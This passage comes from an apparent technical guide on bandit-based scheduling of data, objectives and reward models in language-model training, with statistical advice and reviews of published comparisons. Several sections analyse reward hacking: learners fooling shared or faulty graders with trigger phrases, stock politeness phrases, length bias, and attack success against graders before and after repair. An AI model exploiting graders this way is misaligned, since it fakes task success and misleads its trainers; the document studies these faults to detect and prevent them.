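An audit checks accepted answers by a method the trainer trusts, such as expert review or a much more thorough test. Moya and colleagues used audits to adjust the learner's updates in their digit task. Auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness from 2.2 to 97.2 percent, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2 percent. The result is encouraging, but the audits were always right and the task had a single known exploit.

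Deciding whether to keep training on an arm takes fewer audits. If 30 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, ten audits have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one wrong answer. If 5 percent are wrong, a 95 percent chance takes 59 audits per arm, or 1,180 for 20 arms. It makes sense to start with the arms whose success rates or shares are rising fastest. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result for learners trained on their own majority answers. Correct labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse if the problems were well chosen, but not if they were chosen at random.

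#### Caps on an arm's share

Capping each arm's share of the draws slows exploitation of the grader but does not prevent it. Suppose a habit takes 100 batches to form and the run trains on one batch per step. If the arm that teaches the habit gets 73 percent of the draws, the habit forms in about 137 steps. A 20 percent cap extends this to 500 steps, and an even split among ten arms extends it to 1,000. The extra time is useful only if the program checks the arm before the habit forms. The cap also restricts sound arms that deserve a large share.

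Arms often share a grader, so a way of fooling it that the learner discovers on one arm may work on all of them. If six of ten arms use the same language model as their grader, and each arm is capped at 20 percent of training, those six could still fill the whole run. A cap on the combined share of all arms that use the same grader would prevent this.

#### Continued sampling of finished tasks

A sampling floor ensures that every arm still produces some rollouts, but the fooled grader will go on accepting them. The program has to grade these rollouts in another way to reveal the habit, and it has to do much more to remove it. In the planted-flaw experiments, with a fully reliable grader at every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required that grader at every second step, and even then the learner kept producing the trigger.

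#### Repairing the grader

Repairing the grader addresses the cause, and works best before training. Zeng and colleagues moved grading to a separate environment that the agent cannot modify, then had one model search for exploits while another fixed the grader. Each fix had to leave legitimate solutions working. On 102 Terminal Bench tasks, the success rate of attacks by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 69.9 to 12.1 percent per attempt, while its success rate on honest attempts fell only from 93.1 to 91.2 percent. When the model could read the grader's code, its attacks still succeeded 63.1 percent of the time. Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested whether a learner trained with the repaired graders exploits them less.

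If the grader is repaired during a run, the program should also discard the arm's old signals, because they came from the faulty grader. If the learner no longer produces any right answers, it may need to return to a checkpoint from before the exploit spread, or train on worked solutions until it gets some answers right again.

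## Scheduling objectives instead of data

A scheduler can also choose among objectives, such as losses, reward functions or auxiliary tasks (tasks included only because they may help with a main task). This choice changes the goal of training, whereas a poor choice among datasets wastes updates but leaves the loss the same. Suppose a summarising model trains for overlap with a human-written summary in three quarters of its updates and for factual accuracy in the rest. If each update is small, the parameters move on average as if the learner were maximising 0.75 × overlap + 0.25 × accuracy. A scheduler that shifts these shares therefore changes how much weight each goal gets.

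Some methods fall between scheduling data and scheduling objectives. The bandit survey by Chen and colleagues describes a pretraining method whose arms are masking patterns. The learner always has to restore hidden words, but the pattern determines which words are hidden. The method uses the fall in loss as part of its signal, and it needed fewer training iterations.

### Choosing auxiliary tasks

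With auxiliary tasks the target is clear, because only the main task's score counts. Guo, Pasunuru and Bansal (2019), in *AutoSeM*, used tasks from GLUE, a collection of nine tests of sentence understanding. They took five of them in turn as the main task and let a bandit choose helpers from the others:

1. For each task, the scheduler keeps a count of successes and failures. It uses Thompson sampling to pick a task, which may be the main task itself.
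2. The learner trains on that task for about 10 batches.
3. The program measures the main task's accuracy on validation data. If it is at least as high as after the previous round, the chosen task gets a success, and otherwise a failure. Old counts fade over time.
4. After about 200 rounds, the program keeps the two auxiliary tasks with the highest estimated success rates, plus any others above 0.5.
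5. A second program tries 15 or 20 fixed mixing ratios of the remaining tasks, with a complete training run for each.

Test scores rose on all five main tasks, by 0.5 to 5.2 points. On MRPC, where the learner decides whether two sentences are paraphrases, accuracy rose from 75.7 to 78.5 percent. The largest gain, on the question-answering task QNLI, is less certain, because validation accuracy there rose by only 1.1 points. The whole procedure takes 16 to 21 times as much computation as one ordinary run.

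A yes-or-no signal is not distorted by units, but it is noisy. A task with no effect on the main task succeeds about half the time, because chance decides whether the score rises or falls. If eight tasks share 200 rounds evenly, each gets 25, and the standard error of a success rate near 0.5 is 0.10. A useless task can therefore easily pass the 0.5 threshold. This may be why 4 of the 11 auxiliary tasks that the bandit had selected got a share of zero in the second stage.

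Choosing tasks by educated guess worked almost as well as using the bandit. For MRPC, Guo and colleagues paired the main task with another paraphrase task and tuned the ratio in the same way. Validation accuracy was 80.8 percent, compared with 81.2 percent for the bandit's selection. The standard deviation between runs was 0.2.

Glover and Hokamp (2019), in *Task Selection Policies for Multitask Learning*, studied the case where performance on every task matters. They trained one model on eight GLUE tasks and compared four ways to choose the next task. Uniform sampling averaged 79.1 on the development set, and the Exp3.S bandit with prediction gain averaged 78.9. Sampling in proportion to dataset size averaged 74.9, mainly because it rarely sampled a small grammar task, whose score fell from 48.2 to 18.5.

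Glover and Hokamp's own method did best, at 80.5. It uses the record of a uniform run to estimate the payoff of other mixtures, giving more weight to the rounds that a new mixture would have chosen more often. It then searches for the fixed mixture with the highest estimate, penalising mixtures that concentrate on a few tasks. In their early experiments, maximising prediction gain did not reliably lower the final loss, so they replaced it with a signal that is zero if a task's loss has not fallen since the last visit, and otherwise higher for tasks with a high loss. On the test set, the model trained with their method scored 77.9, slightly below the 78.3 of models trained on each task separately.

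### Alternating between metrics

People who train text generators often have several metrics and no agreed way to combine them. *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) uses an Exp3 bandit to choose which metric the learner receives as its reward. In one experiment, the learner wrote questions about a passage, and the bandit's three arms were the metrics ROUGE-L, QPP and QAP. ROUGE-L measures overlap with a human-written question. QPP is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the new question paraphrases the human one, and QAP is the probability that a question-answering model answers the new question correctly.

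In the simpler version, the learner trains on the chosen metric for 100 batches. The program then measures all three metrics on validation data, rescales each to between 0 and 1 using percentiles of its recent history, and gives the bandit the average as its reward.

The hierarchical version has a separate bandit for each metric. Every 300 batches, a controller activates the bandit for the metric with the lowest rescaled score. That bandit can choose any of the three rewards for training but is scored only on its own metric. The ROUGE-L bandit did not choose the ROUGE-L reward most often, which suggests that training on the other two rewards also raised ROUGE-L.

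| Training reward | ROUGE-L | QPP | QAP | Relevance, rated by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L only | 46.64 | 29.09 | 55.07 | 4.28 |
| QAP only | 46.65 | 30.03 | 57.60 | – |
| All three in fixed alternation | 46.75 | 30.03 | 56.51 | 4.40 |
| Random choice | 46.75 | 30.04 | 56.56 | – |
| Single bandit | 46.80 | 30.15 | 56.92 | 4.56 |
| Hierarchical bandit | 46.84 | 30.07 | 56.78 | 4.55 |

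The bandits beat fixed alternation only slightly on the automatic metrics. The human ratings are better evidence, because neither the learner nor the bandit received them. The gain in relevance was statistically significant, and a second experiment, in which the learner turned database entries into sentences, gave a similar result. Ratings of coherence hardly changed.

The bandit's payoff is the level of the validation scores, not their change during the round. While all the scores are rising, most payoffs are close to 1 whichever metric the bandit chose, so it learns little from them about which metric to choose.

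Pasunuru and colleagues did not compare the bandits with a fixed weighted sum of the metrics. They argue that trying 100 weights for each of n metrics would take 100ⁿ runs. But a coarser search is feasible, since three weights that sum to 1, varied in steps of 0.25, have only 15 combinations. Their reinforcement-learning runs took about a day each on one graphics processor.

### Objectives on different scales

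Objectives often come in different units. Suppose a scheduler compares three objectives by how much each score rises in a round, with these invented numbers:

| Objective | Rise this round | Typical change per round so far | Rise ÷ typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap (0–100) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Factual accuracy (0–1) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1 |
| Correct format (0–1), already mastered | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |

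The raw rise in overlap is 13 times the rise in accuracy. If the trainer had recorded overlap as a fraction, the same learner's overlap would have risen by 0.008, less than a seventh of the rise in accuracy.

Dividing each rise by the objective's own typical change cancels the units, but it also makes the format score look as useful as the others, even though that score has stopped improving and only fluctuates by chance. Setting a minimum for the divisor fixes this. With a minimum of 0.01 for format, its result drops from 1 to 0.2. The division also treats a typical change in format as equal in value to a typical change in accuracy. The trainer may not agree, so they have to decide how much each objective matters.

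Reward scale also affects the learner. In plain gradient descent, multiplying a reward by 100 makes the update 100 times as large, so an objective can dominate training even if the scheduler picks it no more often than the others. Common optimisers such as Adam divide updates by an average of recent gradient sizes, but when objectives alternate, that average covers all of them, so the objective with larger gradients still dominates. GRPO avoids this by dividing advantages by their standard deviation within each problem.

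*SAW* (2026) weights each objective by its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of its scores in a batch divided by their mean), so that nearly finished objectives add less noise to the updates. A scheduler could use the same measure, although SAW is not itself a bandit method. The paper reports consistent improvements with two reinforcement-learning methods on two families of tasks. For pass-or-fail scores with success rate p, the coefficient is √((1 − p)/p), which is 0.1 at p = 0.99, 1 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01. Using it directly as a weight would fade out finished objectives as intended, but would also put very high weight on rare successes, including any that come from grader errors.

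### Settling on the easiest objective

If the reward comes from the same metrics that the scheduler chooses among, the scheduler can settle on whichever is easiest to raise. Suppose a round of training on politeness lowers correctness by 0.01 but raises politeness by 0.10 because the learner adds stock phrases. A round on correctness raises correctness by 0.02 and leaves politeness unchanged.

| Payoff | Politeness arm | Correctness arm |
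|---|---|---|
| Gain in the chosen metric | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Average gain over both metrics | 0.045 | 0.01 |
| Gain in correct answers on validation problems | −0.01 | 0.02 |

Averaging the metrics, as DORB does, still favors politeness here. A separate validation score favors correctness only because the trainer chose correctness as the target. If politeness matters too, the validation score has to include it at a suitable weight. Any metric, like other graders, can also have exploitable errors.

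LASeR chooses among reward models, which score a learner's responses in place of human judges, and its payoff comes from the learner's own training loss. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with four reward models as arms:

1. The scheduler computes an average embedding of a batch of 16 prompts and picks the reward model with the highest upper confidence bound for prompts of that kind.
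2. The learner writes 30 responses to each prompt, and the chosen reward model scores them.
3. The program forms pairs of a better-scored and a worse-scored response, and trains the learner to prefer the better one.
4. The payoff is the negative of the training loss, rescaled by its history.

The main part of the loss is −log σ(m), where σ is the logistic function and m measures how far the learner has shifted probability from the worse response to the better one. At m = 1.0 the loss is 0.31, and at m = 0.2 it is 0.60. The scheduler therefore favors reward models whose preferences the learner picks up easily. A reward model that ranks at random gets a low payoff, because the learner can't predict its preferences. But a reward model that always prefers longer responses is easy to learn from, so it could get a higher payoff than one that detects subtle errors in reasoning.

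The table gives average accuracy on three reasoning and knowledge tests.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| LASeR | 76.32 |
| Pairs on which the reward models agree most | 75.41 |
| Single reward model with the best leaderboard score | 74.87 |
| Random reward model for each batch | 74.74 |
| Average of all four scores | 73.65 |

The results come from single runs on tests with 556, 1,000 and 3,182 questions, so each average has a standard error of about 0.7 points. LASeR's lead over random choice is suggestive, but its lead over the agreement method could be due to chance. On open-ended requests, a language-model judge picked LASeR's responses over those from the best single reward model 56 percent of the time, and over those from the score average 73 percent.

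Averaging the scores may have done badly partly because the reward model with the widest range of scores has the most influence on the average. The agreement method ignores the size of the scores and did better, though it also discarded most of the pairs. Nguyen and colleagues report that LASeR copes with noisy and underperforming reward models, which is reassuring about random errors but weaker evidence that it can handle consistent faults that are easy to learn.

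### Wearing out a validation set

A separate validation score becomes less reliable the more often the program uses it to make choices. Suppose many versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 80 percent, and the program tests each on the same 400 examples. The standard error of one score is √(0.8 × 0.2/400), or 2 points. If the versions make independent mistakes, the best score is on average:

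| Number of scores | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% |
| 20 | 83.7% |
| 200 | 85.5% |
| 2,000 | 86.9% |
| 10,000 | 87.7% |

No version is better than 80 percent. The excess is smaller in a real run because successive versions of a model make many of the same mistakes.

A bandit repeats choices that happened to precede good scores on those 400 examples, rather than simply keeping the version with the best score. With a few arms, this does limited harm because the scheduler can adjust only a few shares. The risk grows as arms are added, and it also grows when the trainer uses the same examples to choose the checkpoint and tune the settings.

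AutoSeM's results on MRPC may show the effect. The full method gained 2.9 points on validation data and 2.8 on the test set. Without the bandit stage, the gains were 2.0 and 0.6, and with a simple grid search in place of the second stage, they were 2.0 and 1.0. These are small differences on one task, but in both reduced versions the test gain was at most half the validation gain.

Enlarging the validation set helps slowly. Keeping the best of 2,000 scores less than 1 point too high would take about 19,000 examples. It takes less computation to draw 400 examples from a large pool for each round and test the learner on them before and after the round, so that no example influences many choices. If a round trains on 320 examples, each test still adds about 40 percent to the computation, so the two together add about 80 percent. Longer rounds reduce this overhead but allow fewer scheduling decisions.

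### When to use a fixed weighted sum

If every grader takes little compute to run, the program can score each rollout on all the objectives at once. It then has every payoff and does not need to pick one objective at a time, so a bandit adds little. Picking one saves computation when the graders are large models. Training with LASeR took half as long as training with the average of all four reward models.

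Recent methods for combining rewards mostly adjust all the weights together. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that two such methods consistently beat fixed weights across several reinforcement-learning algorithms, datasets and model families. The gains were limited when objectives truly conflicted. With two 8-billion-parameter models, shorter responses were less accurate, and a schedule cannot determine how much accuracy to give up for a shorter response.

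A fixed weighted sum is the better choice when the weights express a judgement, such as how much helpfulness to give up for safety, because a bandit would set them according to which score is easier to raise. Fixed weights also make sense with two or three objectives, since a coarse search over the weights takes only a few runs. The trainer should put the scores on a common scale using constants chosen before the run, because dividing by a running average would change the weights during training.

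Maximizing a weighted sum of objectives can't find every compromise between them. Suppose the only possible models score 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.4 and 0.4 on two objectives. For any weights that add up to 1, the balanced model's weighted sum is 0.4, while at least one of the other models gets 0.5 or more, so the balanced model is never selected. Alternating between the objectives in fixed proportions has the same limitation, since it approximates a weighted sum. If both objectives must reach a minimum score, the trainer should set that minimum as a constraint.

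A bandit is easiest to justify when there are many candidate auxiliary tasks, one clear target and little knowledge of which tasks help. Even then, it may be more useful for finding a mixture of tasks than for controlling the final run. AutoSeM trained its final models with fixed ratios, and the best policy in Glover and Hokamp's comparison was also a static mixture.

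## Testing a learned schedule against fixed mixtures

A trainer can test a bandit scheduler in two stages. The first is a short trial with planted arms, where the trainer already knows how much training each arm should get, so mistakes in the signal or the program are easy to see. The second compares full training runs that use the schedule with runs that use fixed mixtures, to see whether the schedule produces a better model. The trial should come first because it takes a fraction of the compute of one full run, while the comparison can take dozens of runs.

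### Planted arms

For reinforcement learning, four useless arms cover the main faults:

- **Random grader:** ordinary problems, with a grader that flips a coin for each rollout.
- **Mastered task:** problems that the learner solved in all of, say, 32 attempts before the trial.
- **Impossible task:** problems whose answer key is a string that the learner never produces.
- **Faulty grader:** a grader that accepts right answers and also any answer containing a certain phrase, which the learner already uses in about 1 rollout in 100.

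The trial also needs an ordinary arm on which the learner improves with practice. If every arm were useless, no division of the rollouts would be better than any other.

| Planted arm | Slope of the success rate | Size of the slope, ignoring direction | Absolute advantage or learnability | Policy improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random grader | 0 on average | Above 0, from chance | Maximum | Slightly above 0 |
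| Mastered task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty grader | High while the phrase spreads, then 0 | Same | Rises to the maximum, then 0 | Above 0 while the phrase spreads, then 0 |

A good scheduler would leave all four planted arms at the sampling floor. None of these signals keeps the faulty-grader arm there, so including it shows how much damage to expect and how soon the trainer's other checks detect it. If the scheduler gives many rollouts to the mastered or impossible arm, the likely causes are a high temperature, a large exploration bonus or a programming error.

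Such an error affected twelve early runs in *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison described below. Two schedulers received the average reward as their signal, although one should have received the absolute advantage and the other the slope. The researchers excluded those runs. The mistake would have shown up within a few steps on a mastered arm, where the average reward is the highest possible.

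For supervised training, the planted arms can be random characters, text the learner has already mastered, and sums whose answers are all one too high.

| Planted arm | Raw loss | Prediction gain | Gain on a fresh batch | Gain on correct target tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | High throughout | Above 0 | About 0 | About 0 |
| Mastered text | At its floor, which may be high | Near 0 with large batches | About 0 | About 0 |
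| Sums that are one too high | High, then low | High, then low | High, then low | Probably negative |

The wrong sums follow a simple rule, so the learner makes real progress on them. Only a signal measured on the target can show that this progress is unwanted.

With five arms and 50 steps of 256 problems, the scheduler makes 12,800 draws. If it sampled the arms evenly, chance would move an arm's share by only about 0.4 percentage points. The trial should still use a few seeds (numbers that fix a run's random choices), because a scheduler can amplify a lucky start.

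### Uniform, averaged and replayed schedules

A learned schedule differs from uniform sampling in its overall proportions, in when it uses each arm, and in how it reacts to the learner. Comparing it only with uniform sampling therefore can't show which difference caused a gain. Two more controls separate these effects: a static mixture with the learned run's average proportions, and a replay of the recorded schedule on a new seed. The scores in this section are invented.

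| Run | Proportions | Timing | Reacts to its own learner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | Equal | Constant | No | 49.0 |
| Static mixture with the learned averages | Learned | Constant | No | 49.4 |
| Replay of the recorded schedule | Learned | Learned | No | 49.6 |
| Learned schedule | Learned | Learned | Yes | 49.6 |

Each row adds one property to the row above. Proportions account for 0.4 of the total gain of 0.6, timing accounts for 0.2, and adaptation adds nothing. A trainer with these results could reuse the recorded schedule without running a bandit, or use the static mixture and accept a slightly lower score.

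The replay should copy the number of problems from each arm at every step, but not the problems themselves. It should also use a different seed from the run that produced the schedule, or it would mostly repeat that run. With several seeds, the trainer can replay the schedule from seed 1 on seed 2, the one from seed 2 on seed 3, and so on, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky schedule.

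The scheduled run and the controls should use equal compute, even if that means different numbers of steps. If the scheduler's measurements add 10 percent to the training time, the controls should train for 10 percent longer, with the learning rate decaying over the longer run. In reinforcement learning, a scheduler that favors problems with long answers makes the model generate more text per step, so runs should match in generated tokens or in time.

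The learned averages aren't necessarily the best static mixture, and a trainer could use the scheduler's development budget to find a better one. A simple way to generate candidates is to raise each domain's share of the data to the power 1/T and rescale the results to sum to 1. For two domains with 90 and 10 percent of the data, T = 1 keeps those shares, T = 2 gives 75 and 25 percent, and a very large T gives nearly equal shares. Chen and colleagues' survey of pretraining mixtures lists values of T between 1.43 and 3.33 for published multilingual models. It also reports that uniform and proportional sampling remain strong baselines and that methods for evaluating mixtures are not standardised.

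### Twelve seeds in reinforcement learning

DataFlex-RL appears to be the most thorough published test of adaptive mixtures for language models. Liang and colleagues compared 13 configurations of data selection, weighting and mixing, keeping the rest of the training recipe fixed. They trained each model with GRPO for 300 steps, with five rollouts per problem, on 15,000 problems split equally among math, logic and science. The score combines 12 tests so that each subject counts for a third. The main experiment used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model and the same 12 seeds for every configuration.

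Training itself worked, since uniform sampling raised the score from 42.01 to 49.77. The first scheduler favored the subject with the lowest average reward, the second favored the subject with the highest upper confidence bound on absolute advantage (as in DUMP), and the third favored the subject whose reward was changing fastest in either direction. The table also gives the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

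| Schedule | Qwen score | Gain over static | 95% interval | Llama score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static, equal shares | 49.00 | – | – | 21.73 |
| Lowest average reward | 49.46 | 0.45 | −0.09 to 1.00 | 21.34 |
| DUMP's signal | 49.61 | 0.61 | −0.02 to 1.25 | 19.89 |
| Size of the reward's slope | 49.16 | 0.16 | −0.61 to 0.93 | 20.66 |
| Uniform baseline, also equal shares | 49.77 | – | – | 21.12 |

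Every interval includes zero. The interval for DUMP's signal on Qwen nearly excludes zero, but on Llama the same scheduler scored 1.84 points below the static mixture. Treating the Llama runs as independent gives an interval of roughly −3.9 to 0.2 for that difference, so the evidence against the scheduler on Llama is about as strong as the evidence for it on Qwen. On Qwen, the eight methods that filtered or reweighted rollouts differed from uniform sampling by between −0.90 and 0.08, and all of their intervals included zero.

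The two rows with equal shares come from separate sets of runs and should differ only by chance, but their Qwen scores are 0.77 points apart, more than any scheduler gained. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2 percent of the time, so the two sets probably differed in some detail of the software or hardware. Someone who compares a new scheduler with old uniform runs could mistake such a difference for an effect of the schedule. Liang and colleagues avoided this by comparing each scheduler with the static runs from its own set. But all three schedulers scored below the other uniform baseline, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer them to ordinary training.

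All three schedulers also used a softmax at a temperature of 1.0, which keeps the shares fairly even, instead of DUMP's original 0.1. The slope-based scheduler may hardly have changed the shares. If one subject's reward rises by 0.01 per step and the others don't change, its share rises only from 33.3 to 33.6 percent, unless the program rescales the slopes. Liang and colleagues say they confirmed from the training logs that the proportions changed, but at this temperature the change was probably small. The results are therefore weak evidence about schedulers that concentrate on one or two arms. Liang and colleagues don't claim that adaptive and fixed mixtures are equivalent.

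On four other models, with three seeds each, the slope-based scheduler's lead over the static mixture was −0.10, 0.23, 0.22 and 1.43 points. The largest lead came on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the scheduler scored 59.65 and the static mixture 58.22. But the uniform baseline scored 59.38 on that model, only 0.27 points below the scheduler.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

When two methods share n seeds, the trainer takes the difference for each seed and computes:

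**95% interval = average difference ± t × s/√n**

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is a factor that is larger when there are fewer seeds. With 12 seeds, t is 2.20. The interval from −0.02 to 1.25 extends 0.635 to either side of its centre, so s is 0.635 × √12/2.20, or about 1.0. With three seeds, t is 4.30 and the interval would be ±2.5 points, four times the observed gain.

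The table assumes that s stays at 1.0. Its last column gives the true gain that an experiment would detect 80 percent of the time.

| Seeds per method | 95% interval | Gain detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.5 | 3.3 |
| 5 | ±1.2 | 1.7 |
| 12 | ±0.6 | 0.9 |
| 24 | ±0.4 | 0.6 |
| 50 | ±0.3 | 0.4 |

Even a comparison with 12 seeds would often miss a true gain of 0.6. Comparing a learned schedule with all three controls, with 24 seeds each, would take 96 runs, which is feasible for small models but not for large ones.

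Sharing seeds hardly reduced the noise. The published intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.75 for the static runs and 0.7 for the runs with DUMP's signal. If the two sets had been unrelated, the differences between paired runs would have had a standard deviation of about 1.03, barely more than the 1.0 observed. This is probably because the learners soon see different problems and write different answers, even when they start from the same seed.

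Picking the best of several methods by their measured scores tends to exaggerate its lead. Suppose four methods are all equal to the control, and scores vary across runs with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. With three seeds per method, the best of the four will appear to beat the control by about 0.4 points on average. A similar bias may explain why the selection method that led after three seeds in DataFlex-RL fell below uniform sampling after twelve.

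### Fixed and adaptive mixtures in pretraining

An earlier comparison for pretraining also found uniform sampling hard to beat. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of two, three or seven text domains. The table gives the change in test perplexity from uniform sampling, so negative numbers are improvements. Grid search and Data Mixing Laws find a fixed mixture from trial runs, while DoReMi and DoGE find one from a preliminary run. Only Skill-It and the paper's own method, Aioli, adjust the proportions during the final run.

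| Method | Datasets improved | Best change | Worst change | Extra training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 4 of 6 | −0.65 | +0.49 | 10 |
| Data Mixing Laws | 4 of 6 | −0.64 | +1.64 | 10 |
| Skill-It | 5 of 6 | −0.73 | +0.55 | One per domain |
| DoReMi | 3 of 6 | −0.39 | +6.90 | 2 |
| DoGE | 1 of 6 | −0.68 | +1.84 | 1 |
| Aioli | 6 of 6 | −0.44 | −0.20 | None |

None of the existing methods beat equal sampling on every dataset. To find out why, Chen and colleagues wrote each method as a prediction of how the proportions affect the losses. For the methods that adjust proportions step by step, the prediction is:

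**next loss on domain i = current loss on domain i − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ pⱼ**

Here pⱼ is the share of domain j, and Aᵢⱼ is how much training on j lowers the loss on i. The researchers then measured the true values of A by taking one partly trained model and continuing its training with many different mixtures. The formula fitted well, with an average R² of 0.947, but the methods often used the wrong values of A. DoReMi, for instance, sets Aᵢⱼ to zero whenever i and j differ, as if training on one domain never helped or harmed another. The accuracy of a method's values for A explained about half the variation in its improvement over equal sampling.

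Aioli measures A during the run. In each round, it trains briefly on batches drawn almost entirely from one domain at a time, in a shuffled order, and records how the validation loss changes on every domain. These batches also train the learner, so the main extra work is the repeated validation. The method credits each domain for its effect on the others, but it needs many measurements when there are many domains.

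The gains were small, 0.5 to 1.2 percent of the perplexity. A grid search for a fixed mixture beat Aioli on four of the six datasets, all four with two or three domains. It did worse on the other two, where ten trial mixtures were probably too few. So with few domains and enough compute for trial runs, searching for a fixed mixture may work better than adapting the mixture during training.

Adaptation helped most when the starting mixture was bad. When the other methods had to learn their proportions from short runs, training on the mixture from Data Mixing Laws gave a perplexity of 37.7 on the seven-domain dataset, worse than the 26.4 from equal sampling. Adjusting that mixture with Aioli during training lowered the perplexity to 25.7. Across all methods and datasets, adding Aioli helped in 28 of 30 cases. The study did not test Online Data Mixing, the bandit method of Albalak and colleagues,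 so it isn't direct evidence about that scheduler.

A grid of fixed mixtures also helps to interpret a more recent result from outside language modelling. *ROAD* (2026) adapts the ratio of previously recorded to newly collected data that a learner trains on. Its average score was 71.95, compared with 62.15 for the best single fixed ratio. But on each of six maze tasks, its lead over the best of the six fixed ratios for that task was only 0.4 to 2.8 points. On five of them, the lead was smaller than the larger of the two reported spreads. Much of the average gain may therefore come from finding a good ratio for each task without tuning, which is still valuable when tuning takes a lot of compute.

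### Why published gains are larger

DataFlex-RL found a gain of 0.61 points for DUMP's signal, while Yu and colleagues report gains over random sampling of 5.2 points for DUMP and 8.2 for PAC with a Qwen2.5 model of the same size. Too few seeds could explain PAC's 1.1-point lead over DUMP with the 32-billion-parameter model, where the interval is about ±2.9 points, but not its 8.2-point gain, where the interval is about ±3.1.

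A more likely explanation is that the tasks differed in how much extra training helped. When Yu and colleagues trained the smaller model on each task separately, it scored 0.931 on knights-and-knaves puzzles, compared with 0.640 under random sampling of all the tasks. On code, the score rose only from 0.217 to 0.250. Shifting rollouts to logic therefore brought a large gain with little loss on other tasks. In DataFlex-RL, scores on the same type of puzzle stayed between 16.5 and 21.3 percent under all four mixtures. None of the schedulers found a task that improved as much with extra training, although the mild temperature may have kept them from concentrating training enough to find one.

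The choice of average matters as well. In Yu and colleagues' average, the single logic test counts for a third of the total. Giving all five tests equal weight changes the gains over random sampling considerably:

| Method, 7B model | Gain with equal weight per subject | Gain with equal weight per test |
|---|---|---|
| SEC | 3.7 points | −1.7 points |
| DUMP | 5.2 points | 0.3 points |
| PAC | 8.2 points | 4.8 points |

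Either average can be right, depending on what the trainer wants from the model, but the trainer should choose one before seeing the results. Liang and colleagues also found that the ranking can depend on which tests are averaged. When they scored nine configurations on six tests that included no logic, the ranking correlated negatively (−0.33) with the ranking on all 12 tests. Rankings under different weightings of all 12 were mostly similar.

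PAC's comparison also lacks a static control to show whether timing matters. The learner spent about 40 percent of the whole run on logic, so a fixed mixture with 40 percent logic might have produced much of the gain. The SEC and DUMP comparisons do not appear to include such a control either.

Who runs the baselines also matters. SEC, for example, performed worse when Gu and colleagues ran it as a baseline than when its creators tested it. Such gaps can arise without carelessness, because researchers usually spend more time tuning their own method, and a scheduler's best temperature can differ between setups.

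Reporting the best checkpoint's score inflates the result, as reusing a validation set does. It also favors schedulers that make scores fluctuate. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors, the best score is on average about 1.5 points too high when the standard deviation is 1 point and about 3.1 points too high when it is 2. Reporting the final checkpoint, or choosing the checkpoint on separate validation data, avoids this inflation.

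### What published recipes do instead

Some developers who publish their training recipes set the mixture by experiment before the run. *Olmix* (2026) describes the method used throughout the development of the open language model Olmo 3:

1. The developers train small models, with at least 15 million parameters, on many different mixtures. The number of models is proportional to the number of domains.
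2. They test each model on the target tasks and fit a formula that predicts each task's result from the proportions.
3. They choose the mixture with the best predicted results, with a penalty for moving far from the natural proportions and a limit on repeating data.

The formula is log-linear, the same form that fitted final losses closely in the Aioli experiments, with an average R² of 0.991. As with any proxy, the method depends on small models responding to the mixture as the large one does.

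Even this was infeasible for reinforcement learning because, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the runs took too much time and compute to test all the options. The developers instead trained an intermediate model on each dataset separately and tracked its test scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. They kept the most promising datasets, filtered out unsuitable problems, and used roughly equal amounts of each domain, with slightly more math and instruction following. They periodically tested the combined mixture to check that training stayed stable. Because they lacked compute and time, they reused the 7-billion-parameter model's mixture for the 32-billion-parameter model. One run of the smaller model took about 15 days, so running twelve seeds of each candidate schedule would have been impractical.

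According to the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, ZAYA1's developers changed the data as the learner improved, but mostly between major stages, when they ran the current learner on the available problems and removed those it solved too often. In one stage with 400 kinds of puzzle, the program gave the highest weight to the kinds it had sampled least, which kept the coverage even. Within each kind, a simple rule raised the difficulty by one level when more than 70 percent of the rollouts on a problem succeeded, and lowered it by one when none did. The developers used a bandit algorithm, Thompson sampling, only in a preliminary step, to find the difficulty at which the learner initially succeeded half the time.

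This approach removes mastered and impossible problems without comparing signals from unlike subjects. Scores rose substantially during post-training, by 20.8 points on AIME 2026 for example, but the developers didn't test the stages separately, so the benefit of refiltering is unknown.

### What to log and when to stop

A trainer who uses a bandit should record enough information to reconstruct the bandit's decisions and replay the schedule later. The table lists readings that should prompt the trainer to intervene.

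| Record | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on held-out target tasks | A fall larger than chance would explain | Return to an earlier checkpoint and use a static mixture |
| Each arm's share, training score and score from a separate grader | The training score rises but the separate score doesn't | Pause the arm and audit the grader |
| Raw signals and their standard errors | Differences between arms stay within the noise | Fix the proportions at their recent average |
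| Intended shares and actual counts | The two disagree | Stop and correct the program |
| Length and repetition in rollouts | Either grows while scores don't | Pause and read the rollouts |

Frequent checks need a strict threshold. If each check has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64 percent chance of at least one. Requiring a fall of three standard errors cuts this to about 3 percent. With 2,000 test problems and a score near 50 percent, the score would have to fall about 4 points below the average of the previous three checks. The average is a better reference than the best score so far, because the best score is partly luck.

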